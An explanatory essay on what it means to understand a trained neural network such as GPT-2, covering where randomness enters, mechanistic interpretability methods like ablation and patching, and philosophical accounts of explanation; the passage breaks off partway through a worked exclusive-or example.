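# Understanding a trained neural network: whether it requires deterministic, predictable behaviour, and what counts as understanding in detail

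## What is known about a trained network, and where randomness enters

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training sets the weights. Large language models, the neural networks behind chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained mostly by predicting the next piece of a text.

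Anyone who has a copy of a trained network can print every number in it, but people dispute whether anyone understands what the network does with those numbers. Randomness comes up early in that dispute because the same model can answer one question in two ways, and the same training recipe can produce two different models. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is compact enough to show where our knowledge ends and where randomness enters.

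### From a prompt to the next word

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to study this model. To process this prompt, a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each name here is a single token, but longer words often split. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers". The program then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text.

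These lists then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer has two parts. One consists of twelve attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes how relevant each token so far is to the current one, and copies in a mix of information from those positions, weighted by relevance. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each part as adding its result to a running total, the residual stream. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, differ with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

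After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Nothing random has happened up to this point. A fixed set of weights defines a fixed function from input to scores, and Wang and colleagues write the model in just that way, as a function M(x) that takes a text and returns logits. (Real machines round their arithmetic, which matters later, but the function itself is as definite as a multiplication table.)

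The program converts the logits, or scores, into probabilities. If z is a token's logit and T is the temperature setting, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Lowering the temperature exaggerates the gaps between scores. In a demonstration by Cho and colleagues with five candidate words left in play, the leading word had a probability of 73.27% at a low temperature and 22.26% at a higher one, barely ahead of the other four. At temperature zero, the program takes the token with the highest score. Otherwise, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

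The random draw can affect the output even when the model reliably scores the right answer above the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56 logits, which at a temperature of one is a probability ratio of about 35 to 1. But the right name's probability averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to", so a program that draws from those probabilities will write the right name about half the time.

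### What people write and what training produces

Training starts from small random weights. The program reads some text and computes probabilities for the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Practical methods refine this rule but keep the same idea.

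A person has to write very little of this. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of Python, in a project called *microgpt*. According to The Daily Compress' summary of the project, *microgpt* (2026), the model has 4,192 weights and a vocabulary of 27 tokens (the letters plus a boundary marker), and it is trained on 32,000 first names. Its loss starts at about 3.3, which is what blind guessing among 27 tokens would give (the natural logarithm of 27 is 3.30). After 1,000 training steps the loss is about 2.37, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about one in eleven.

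None of those 200 lines contains a rule about which letters follow which. Whatever the program has picked up about names is in the 4,192 numbers. The same is true of larger networks, where nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule for working out who received the drink. The *architecture* is the network's layers, its operations and how they connect. People design it, and they also write the training code and the objective (predict the next token). Training produces the weights and, with them, a *learned computation*, the procedure the network actually follows from input to output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Gyges makes the same distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* and notes how odd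 it is that people have to reverse-engineer something they made.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who argue about randomness in networks tend to treat four different properties as one. A system is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same complete input and state. It is *reproducible* if someone who controls only some of the conditions can run it again and get the same result. It is *predictable* if a person or a simpler model can forecast its output without running it. It is *stable* if small changes to its inputs, its settings or the choices made in analysing it lead to only small changes in the results.

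Many computer versions of patience number their deals. A player who types in deal 1,000 gets the same cards every time, so the shuffle is deterministic, and anyone with the same game can reproduce it. But the player cannot predict the top card without letting the program deal, and the shuffle is not stable, since deal 1,001 looks nothing like deal 1,000. A process can also be predictable overall without being reproducible. Nobody can make a coin fall the same way twice on purpose, but a thousand tosses will almost always give between 450 and 550 heads.

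The deal number is a *random seed*, a number that fixes a whole sequence of seemingly random choices. Machine learning uses seeds too. Karpathy's program sets its seed to 42, so two people who run it on different computers get identical results, according to *How a GPT Works Line by Line*, an illustrated guide to the code. Repeating the training reproduces the network's 4,192 numbers but does not explain them.

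### Where variation enters

Variation gets into work with language models in four places.

1. Training. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, lists random starting weights, the random order and division of the data, and dropout, a technique that switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. Different starting weights lead the procedure to different final weights. A seed fixes these choices. It does not fix everything, because software libraries may pick among several methods for the same operation, and different chips can give slightly different numerical results. Small discrepancies then accumulate over a long run. How much the resulting models differ in what they do is an empirical matter, which experiments with many seeds address.

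2. Serving the model. A company that runs a model for the public processes many requests together in a batch. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, one user's repeated prompt can produce different outputs depending on how many other requests share its batch, because the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* makes a point here that sounds like a contradiction: a server's run from input to logits can count as deterministic, and yet not from the point of view of the person using it. The definitions above resolve it. Given the complete batch, the server returns the same numbers. The user controls only one prompt in the batch, and so cannot reproduce the result.

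3. Drawing tokens. This randomness is deliberate. Besides the temperature, operators can restrict the draw to the k most probable tokens, or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Raschka calls the variety a feature, since it keeps a chat program from repeating itself. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, though not the variation that comes from serving.

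4. Analysing the model. A researcher who wants to explain a network picks example texts, a measure of success and a way of disturbing the network's parts, and a colleague may pick differently. Some tools bring in chance of their own. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that researchers train to break down the activity of the first, and its training has a random start like any other.

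Of these four sources of randomness, only training changes the weights. The other three leave the function from input to scores unchanged, so researchers can study a model as one fixed object even if its answers vary from one minute to the next.

### Three levels of description

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described in three ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists them as the task (what the system computes and why), the algorithm (which representations and steps achieve it) and the implementation (how physical hardware carries out those steps). Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are ways of analysing one system, not larger and smaller parts of it.

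A chess program shows the difference. Its task is to return a good move for any position. One algorithm for this, minimax, tries each move, each reply to it and so on to a certain depth, scores the final positions, and assumes that both players choose what is best for them. Another, alpha–beta pruning, does the same but abandons a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. Both return the same move, so a record of games could not distinguish them, though their running times might. An algorithm also does not depend on particular hardware. Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm before the first computers existed and, as *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) recounts, ran it in his head. Belle, a chess machine at Bell Labs, ran alpha–beta pruning on purpose-built circuitry.

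We understand a language model fairly well at the task level, because people wrote down its training objective. This lets us predict some of its behaviour without examining the network's internals. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2024 based on the idea that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The result doesn't show how GPT-4 counts, which is a question for the algorithm level.

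The word "algorithm" is ambiguous here. Some researchers, including Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), apply Marr's scheme to the learning process and put the training procedure at the algorithm level. In that usage, engineers know all three levels because they wrote or chose them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) instead applies the scheme to the trained network. It finds that, without some interpretation of the network's internals, the scheme can only be used trivially, by calling the embeddings the representations and the run from input to output the algorithm. Applying the scheme to the trained network seems right for a question about what that network computes, because the steps that take GPT-2 from "John gave a drink to" to "Mary" are not in the training code and researchers have to find them.

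### Finding the learned computation

That search is the work of *mechanistic interpretability*, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Some methods only record activations while the model runs, while others intervene by changing something inside the model and observing the output.

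Researchers first look for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that they take to represent something, such as a curve in an image or a topic in a text. A single neuron, the smallest unit of the network, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually define a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of many neurons.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers did not work out what the MLPs contribute, although disabling every MLP after the first layer makes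 the model fail at the task.

*Ablation* means switching off part of a network to see what changes. One method sets a head's output to zero, but later parts of the network may rely on that head's usual level of activity, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. Ablating some heads can also change what others do. When they switched off the heads that normally copy the name, some other heads that had been nearly idle took over the copying, so a test that removed only the main heads would have understated their role.

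*Patching* replaces a part's activity with activity from another input instead of switching it off. Researchers run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but insert at a chosen head the activations from a sentence with different names, and measure how much the gap between the two logits shrinks. Path patching, a version that Wang and colleagues introduced, makes the swap only along chosen routes between parts, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other heads. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect. Two of these worked against the right answer, since the model preferred "Mary" more strongly when their activity was swapped out. Wang and colleagues did not know why training had produced these two heads, but speculated that they might be a hedge against mistakes that training penalizes heavily.

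## Standards of understanding, and whether any of them requires determinism

Wang and colleagues explained only part of how GPT-2 small handles the sentence about Mary and John. Whether that counts as understanding depends on the standard. Under some standards, understanding means being able to follow the calculation. Under others, it means knowing what would happen if something were different, or having an account of the real parts that produce the behaviour. Hardly any of the definitions mention chance, so its effect on each has to be worked out.

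### Following the calculation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Karpathy's *microgpt*, with 4,192 weights, might barely qualify. At roughly one multiplication per weight and ten seconds per multiplication, a person could calculate the scores for the next letter in about twelve hours. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so one token would take about 40 years of nonstop work. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks human limits confine the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. He also concludes, contrary to a common belief,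 that no type of model is understandable by nature, since a long enough list of rules is harder to work through than a small neural network.

*Decomposability* means that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree meets this standard if each branching point is something like "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". GPT-2 does not, because its individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Even a simple model's weights can be misread. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Reading that weight as the effect of the vaccine would therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

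*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's original sense, concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at one particular solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. They have no such proof for deep networks, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites the lack of a unique solution as a reason deep models are less transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead applies the term to models whose computation from input to output is fully open to inspection. Read literally, that would include GPT-2, since anyone can download its weights. Lipton's sense is more useful here because it separates knowledge of the training from knowledge of the trained network.

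In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that matter for knowing and justifying the result). The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they contain more steps than anyone could examine.

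To escape opacity in this sense, a person has to know every relevant element, so the standard depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it. A printout of GPT-2's weights and activations would be similarly hard to learn from.

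Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* criticises both accounts. Humphreys sometimes attributes opacity to the speed of computers, but a person can read the log of a fast calculation afterwards, so the opacity must come from size and complexity. Against Lipton, Creel argues that following one input through to its output is not enough, because that path might be the one that leads straight to an error message. If Lipton instead means that a person must be able to follow every path, then the person needs a map of how the parts work together, and we should ask for that map.

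Creel therefore distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a system carries out. Climate models lose it when programmers add local fixes that have no scientific rationale but keep the program running.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code realizes the algorithm. Cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and discovered coding errors that nobody had noticed.
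- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened in one particular run, on its actual hardware and data. Telescopes carried by balloons need it, because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the measurements.

A person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Creel thinks deep networks lack functional transparency, because we know how the learning algorithm works but not how the learned algorithm classifies inputs.

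### Knowing what would happen

The philosopher Henk de Regt considers understanding partly a skill. According to *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), he holds that a person who understands can anticipate what follows from a theory without a full derivation. De Regt calls a theory that allows this *intelligible*. The usual example is a gas in a sealed can. A person can see without calculating that heating the can raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

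An intelligible account of GPT-2's circuit would work in the same way. Some of its heads steer attention away from a repeated name, so a person who understood the circuit would expect it to work less well on a sentence where both names occur twice. They might be wrong, since the MLPs or another head could still produce the right answer, but they would have a reason for their expectation before running the model.

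On James Woodward's account, an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe such explanations as showing patterns of counterfactual dependence. Patching experiments provide such answers, for example how far the gap between "Mary" and "John" would have shrunk if one head had received different names. A researcher with many patching results could answer many of Woodward's questions and still lack a quick sense of what the model will do next, which is what de Regt is looking for.

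Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. This definition excludes the easy way to answer what-if questions about a network, which is to change something and run it.

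The "or" in the definition matters because no one can come close to predicting a large language model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs at present, whereas a practical goal can be quite modest. Suppose an engineer finds a direction in a model's activations that is associated with swearing, removes it, and the swearing stops. The engineer has used knowledge of a mechanism to achieve a goal, but may know almost nothing else about the model. The definition seems to work better as a scale than as a pass-or-fail test, with understanding increasing as people can predict and control more of what the network does.

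### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are stricter about the form this knowledge must take, and count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions.

1. It must be *model-level*. It explains why the network gives the probabilities it gives, and leaves aside the surrounding software that draws tokens, calls tools or combines several models.

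2. It must be *ontic*, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network. Rules of thumb that help a person to predict the network, but correspond to nothing inside it, don't qualify.

3. It must be *causal-mechanistic*. It goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Correlations don't meet this condition, and neither do statements of purpose ("the heart is for pumping blood") or appeals to general laws.

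4. It must be *falsifiable*, so that it yields predictions that could turn out wrong.

Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 does well on most of these standards. It is about the network's scores, refers to particular heads, and makes predictions that ablation can disprove. It is weakest on the requirement for an unbroken chain, because it leaves the MLPs in the middle unexplained.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A description of minimax would be behaviourally faithful to a chess program that uses alpha–beta pruning, but its steps would differ from the program's.

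Several explanations might meet all four conditions, and researchers then need grounds for preferring one. The problem is real, since two research teams have published incompatible mechanisms for the same small model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, respond with a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and they define many of them mathematically. If E is an explanation and x the data that researchers had when they devised it, then:

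- *Accuracy* is P(x | E), the probability of those data if the explanation is right.
- *Fruitfulness* is the same quantity for data that researchers did not have at the time.
- *Co-explanation* is the logarithm of P(x | E) divided by the product of the probabilities that E gives to each observation separately. It is high when an explanation ties observations together, as when one fault would account for ten errors at once.
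- *Simplicity* has several versions, such as the number of things the explanation posits, or the length of its shortest description.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if it sits at a local maximum of log P(x | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity. No small edit then improves the fit by more than it costs in added complexity. An explanation that people can rescue from any contrary result by adding one more exception does badly here.

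They treat falsifiability and a causal mechanism as essential, and simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between rival explanations. They favour compact proofs among the existing methods because this method takes account of many virtues together. It judges an explanation partly by how far it shortens a proof about the network's performance.

Suppose GPT-2 prefers the right name on 993 of a thousand sentences, in line with the rate that Wang and colleagues measured. Under this definition of accuracy, an explanation on which the model always prefers the right name has an accuracy of zero, because it rules out the seven errors. An explanation that gives the right name a 99.3% chance each time does better, with a log accuracy of about −42 compared with minus infinity for the first. The seven errors aren't random, since GPT-2 would make the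 same ones again on the same sentences. The 0.7% chance of error represents what the explanation leaves out, and a better explanation would shrink it.

So probabilities can belong in an explanation of a deterministic system. How many it needs depends on how finely it divides the system up, and people disagree about whether there is one correct way to do that. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is uniquely mechanistic. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and, to a researcher who studies ion channels, a whole mechanism. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

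This puts them at odds with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that a network has a single idealized explanation for its behaviour on a given set of inputs, and that researchers should aim to uncover it. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and goals. For example, someone who has to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer its tone.

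Williams and colleagues argue more broadly that interpretability researchers already rely on philosophical assumptions and would do better to examine them. One of their examples is the word "feature", which researchers use both for a pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. Whether a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge is a question about content, while whether it does so with one neuron or a combination of thousands is a question about vehicles. An experiment that answers one question may not answer the other. Williams and colleagues also think the field is too quick to dismiss the study of behaviour, since a system's failures are evidence about its mechanism. GPT-4's trouble with lists of 29 letters would be an example.

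### Explaining an event that happened by chance

In Carl Hempel's best-known account of explanation, one explains an event by deducing it from laws of nature and the facts of the case. This doesn't work when the laws give only probabilities, so in 1965 Hempel added *inductive-statistical* explanation. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate it with a patient who has breast cancer. The explanation combines a statistical law, that people with a mutated *BRCA1* gene have a raised probability of the disease, with the fact that this patient has the mutation. These premises make the conclusion likely but not certain.

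Philosophers soon found that high probability, which Hempel required of a statistical explanation, is neither sufficient nor necessary for explaining an outcome. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a fortnight, but so does nearly everyone who takes nothing, so the vitamin C doesn't explain the recovery. And some good explanations give the outcome a low probability. Paresis, a form of brain damage, develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get it, but the syphilis is still part of the explanation when someone does.

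Wesley Salmon's *statistical relevance* account correctly excludes vitamin C and includes syphilis. It says that a factor X helps to explain an outcome Y if P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y), that is, if learning X raises or lowers the probability of Y. But the account is too permissive, because correlated things change each other's probabilities even when neither causes the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that ice cream sales are correlated with shark attacks as well as with temperature. Salmon later moved to an account based on causal processes, from which Ayonrinde and Jaburi's third condition partly derives.

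Peter Railton proposed a different repair in 1978, using radioactive decay, which according to standard quantum theory would remain random however much we knew. His explanation starts from physical theory, which describes how a particle can escape from a nucleus and gives the probability of decay within a time t as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is a constant for the type of nucleus. For uranium-238, the probability of decay within one year is about one in 6.4 billion. From the theory and the fact that a particular nucleus was uranium-238, Railton strictly deduces that it had that probability of decaying during the year. He then adds that it did decay, which is not part of the deduction.

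Critics object that such an account explains the probability of the event but not the event itself. The uranium-238 nucleus next to the one that decayed had the same one chance in 6.4 billion, but it didn't decay. If the same facts fit either outcome equally well, they can hardly explain why this one occurred. Salmon accepted that consequence, replying that if the world is indeterministic, the mechanism and the probability are all there is to know. That reply seems right, though it means nobody can say why this nucleus decayed and its neighbour did not.

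For a language model the objection has much less force. When a program draws a token, it typically generates a number between 0 and 1. Each possible token covers a stretch of that range equal to its probability, and the program picks the token whose stretch contains the number. If "Mary" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.49 and the number is 0.31, the program writes "Mary". Anyone who has the probabilities and the number can derive the outcome with certainty, so the single event has a complete explanation. That explanation isn't very interesting, though, because the way the model connects Mary with the drink affects the outcome only through the 0.49 probability.

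### What a random draw does to each standard

None of these standards requires the system to be deterministic, though a few come close enough to need an argument.

Simulatability does not require determinism. A person working through the calculation by hand can treat the random number as one more input, just as they could replay a game of backgammon from a record of the dice. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes the usual test as reproducing a model's output within a reasonable margin of error, so the standard does not demand exactness either. Decomposability also allows randomness, since "pick a token in proportion to its probability" is easier to explain than almost anything else in the system. De Regt's intelligibility is compatible with chance too. People can grasp the theory of gases even though it is statistical. Woodward's what-if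 questions can be about probabilities. For example, one can calculate exactly how lowering the sampling temperature would change the probability of the most likely word.

On Humphreys's definition, a random draw makes a process opaque if nobody kept the number drawn, assuming that number counts as relevant. This is ordinary ignorance, which an operator can remedy by saving the number. Essential opacity comes instead from the quantity of steps, and a simulation with no randomness can be as opaque as any other. Creel's functional and structural transparency concern the algorithm and the code, which a random draw does not change.

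Run transparency suffers most in practice. To know what happened when a commercial chat program produced a given answer, a person would need the random number, the other requests in the batch and details of the hardware, and users have none of these. The problem is the missing records, because a run can be transparent even when random events affect it. Cosmic rays hit a balloon telescope at random, but suitable hardware can detect the bits they flip, and the engineers then know what happened in that run.

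Lipton's standard of algorithmic transparency requires a result that doesn't depend on the random choices made in training, which is closer to stability, as the previous section used the term, than to determinism. It looks most like a demand for determinism because it involves a proof that training reaches a unique solution. But a program that trains a linear model may go through the examples in a random order, take a different route every time and, with suitable step sizes, still approach the same weights. Conversely, a program that trains a deep network from a fixed seed can repeat the run exactly, but that doesn't prove anything about where another seed would lead.

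The sensible reading of "predict" in Sharkey and colleagues' definition is "give the right probabilities". If it meant foretelling the exact text every time, nobody without the random numbers could understand a model at any temperature above zero. By the same reasoning, nobody would understand a fair die, which seems absurd. Predicted probabilities can still fail a test, so they also meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement of falsifiability. If a researcher predicts that GPT-2 will write "Mary" 49% of the time and it does so 300 times in a thousand, anyone would drop the prediction, even though it doesn't strictly rule out that result.

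Their model-level condition excludes the random draw of an output by definition, because they describe networks as deterministic functions and seek to explain the probabilities those functions produce. They assume determinism, but the condition does not depend on it. If an engineer left dropout on while people used a model, for example, the network's scores would vary from run to run. A researcher could still record which units dropout had silenced and compare the steps of the explanation with the activations for that pattern.

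Determinism still makes research much easier. When researchers switch off a head in GPT-2 and the scores change, they know that switching it off caused the change, whereas a biologist would have to repeat the experiment on many animals and average the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene wherever they like, but that understanding remains elusive. They do see a limit when data are purely random, because no explanation can compress them, but a language model's output is far from purely random.

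### Prediction and understanding come apart

The surest way to predict GPT-2's scores is to run a second copy of GPT-2 on the same hardware and software settings. The predictions will be right every time, but we will learn nothing from them about how the model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such predictions to an oracle's prophecies, which we may have reason to trust because of the oracle's record, even though they don't explain why anything will happen.

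Creel gives the example of a model that the economist Ray Fair published in 1978, in which a strong economy outweighs other factors and returns the governing party to power. The correlation is fairly robust, and a person could use it to forecast elections. Political scientists still didn't consider the model a satisfying theory, because it left out the process by which the economy affects votes.

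Understanding without exact prediction is common in genetics. If two healthy parents each carry one faulty copy of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis, each child has a one in four chance of inheriting both faulty copies and so having the disease. Geneticists can describe how a parent's cells divide so that each egg or sperm carries one copy of the gene, and how two faulty copies lead to the disease. They can also answer what-if questions. For example, the risk would be close to zero if only one parent were a carrier. They can't predict which copies a child will get before the child is conceived, but it would be strange to conclude from this that they don't understand how cystic fibrosis is inherited.

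Erasmus and colleagues use a related distinction to argue that neural networks are already explainable. They review the main philosophical accounts of explanation, including Hempel's deductive one, and argue that each applies to networks as it would to any other phenomenon. A longer and more complicated explanation may be harder to understand, but they hold that it is still an explanation. On this view, the full list of GPT-2's multiplications explains why "Mary" gets the higher score. They use "interpretation" to mean the further work of turning that explanation into one that people can understand.

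Beisbart and Räz think this way of dividing up the terms is rather stipulative. Computer scientists who ask for explainability are clearly asking for something they don't yet have, and Beisbart and Räz would define both explainability and interpretability in terms of understanding. Both sides accept that a complete derivation of an output can leave people with no better understanding, which probably matters more than the choice of words. Determinism supplies such a derivation, and a person could check every line of GPT-2's by spending 40 years on each token.

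### Understanding a network, and understanding the world with one

People sometimes want to understand a network in order to learn about something else. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if a network outperforms every tool humans have designed in some scientific field, it probably represents something about the world that we don't know yet. They mention protein folding, where networks can predict structures that people cannot work out. A biologist who studied such a network would be interested in it only as a way to learn about proteins.

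Philosophers disagree about whether scientists must understand a network before they can use it to understand something else. De Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientific understanding needs intelligible means, so a network that nobody understands could tell a doctor whether a tumour is cancerous without improving anyone's understanding of tumours. Beisbart and Räz contrast this with the view of Emily Sullivan, who thinks the real obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence about how the model relates to what it models. She argues, in a case study of a network that identifies melanoma, that scientists can learn about melanoma from the network even if they know little about how it works, provided that they have good evidence for the link.

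An example Lipton takes from medical research supports Sullivan's emphasis, at least in one direction. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The model's arithmetic and data were correct. Asthma patients had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A person could understand the model's rule completely and still draw the wrong conclusion about asthma. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given these patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

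## Does building a network amount to understanding it?

The engineers who design a network choose its layers and arithmetic, write its training objective, and can read every weight, so they know far more about it than the doctors or hospitals that use it. Some researchers think this knowledge amounts to understanding the network, and that people who deny it are inventing a mystery. Others think a designer can know all of this without knowing how the network gets from an input to an output.

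### The case that designers already understand

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, defend the first view. They borrow the word *mysterianism*, which names the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, and object to extending that idea to machines. They write that claiming we don't know how neural networks work is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

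They point to three things we know about any network. We know its mechanistic structure, because we designed and built it. We know its functional role, meaning what it is for. We also know the mathematical function we train it to approximate, since we supply the inputs and the target outputs. For GPT-2, the structure is the stack of attention heads and MLPs, the role is to continue a text, and the function maps the text so far to the probabilities of the next token.

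The claim about structure is easiest to defend by looking at a single unit. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, s. If the function is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the unit does the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has heart disease, given their age and blood pressure. Logistic regression is well understood, and a network is many similar units connected together. On this argument, someone who understands one unit has nothing new to learn from a thousand of them.

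Networks often surprise the people who made them, but Guest and colleagues argue that this doesn't rule out understanding. They say that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways we cannot predict or control, and that experts still understand them. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is a good example. Its motion follows Newton's laws and involves no chance. But if it swings widely, nobody can forecast its position for long, because the smallest error in measuring its starting position keeps growing. Physicists don't take this unpredictability as a failure to understand it.

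This seems right but incomplete, and it is a good reason not to treat unpredictability as proof of ignorance. But physicists know more about the double pendulum than its equations. They know that small swings are regular and large ones chaotic, that its total energy stays constant without friction, and roughly how fast a forecast goes wrong. They had to work these things out after they had the equations. People disagree about whether anyone has done the equivalent work for a large network.

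Part of the disagreement is only about what "black box" means. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta describes a black box as something that turns inputs into outputs without any indication of how. She concludes that neural networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about their architecture and workings. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that people call networks black boxes because their inner workings elude understanding, even though their structure is transparent. A person could consistently accept both statements.

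### From one unit to many

A very small example can test the idea that many units bring nothing new. *Exclusive-or* takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A hallway light with a switch at each end works like this.

Suppose a single unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, and answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. (For a logistic unit, this is when the probability exceeds one half.) To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

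- Inputs 0 and 0 give no, so b ≤ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give yes, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 give yes, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give no, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work and training cannot find one.

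Three units can compute whether exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1 when each input is either 0 or 1. Two hidden units receive the inputs, and an output unit receives the hidden units' values. The first hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is positive, which happens if at least one input is 1. The second outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive, which happens only if both are 1. Otherwise, each outputs 0. The output unit subtracts the second hidden unit's value from the first's, subtracts another 0.5, and outputs 1 if the result is positive.

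| Inputs | "At least one" | "Both" | Total at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
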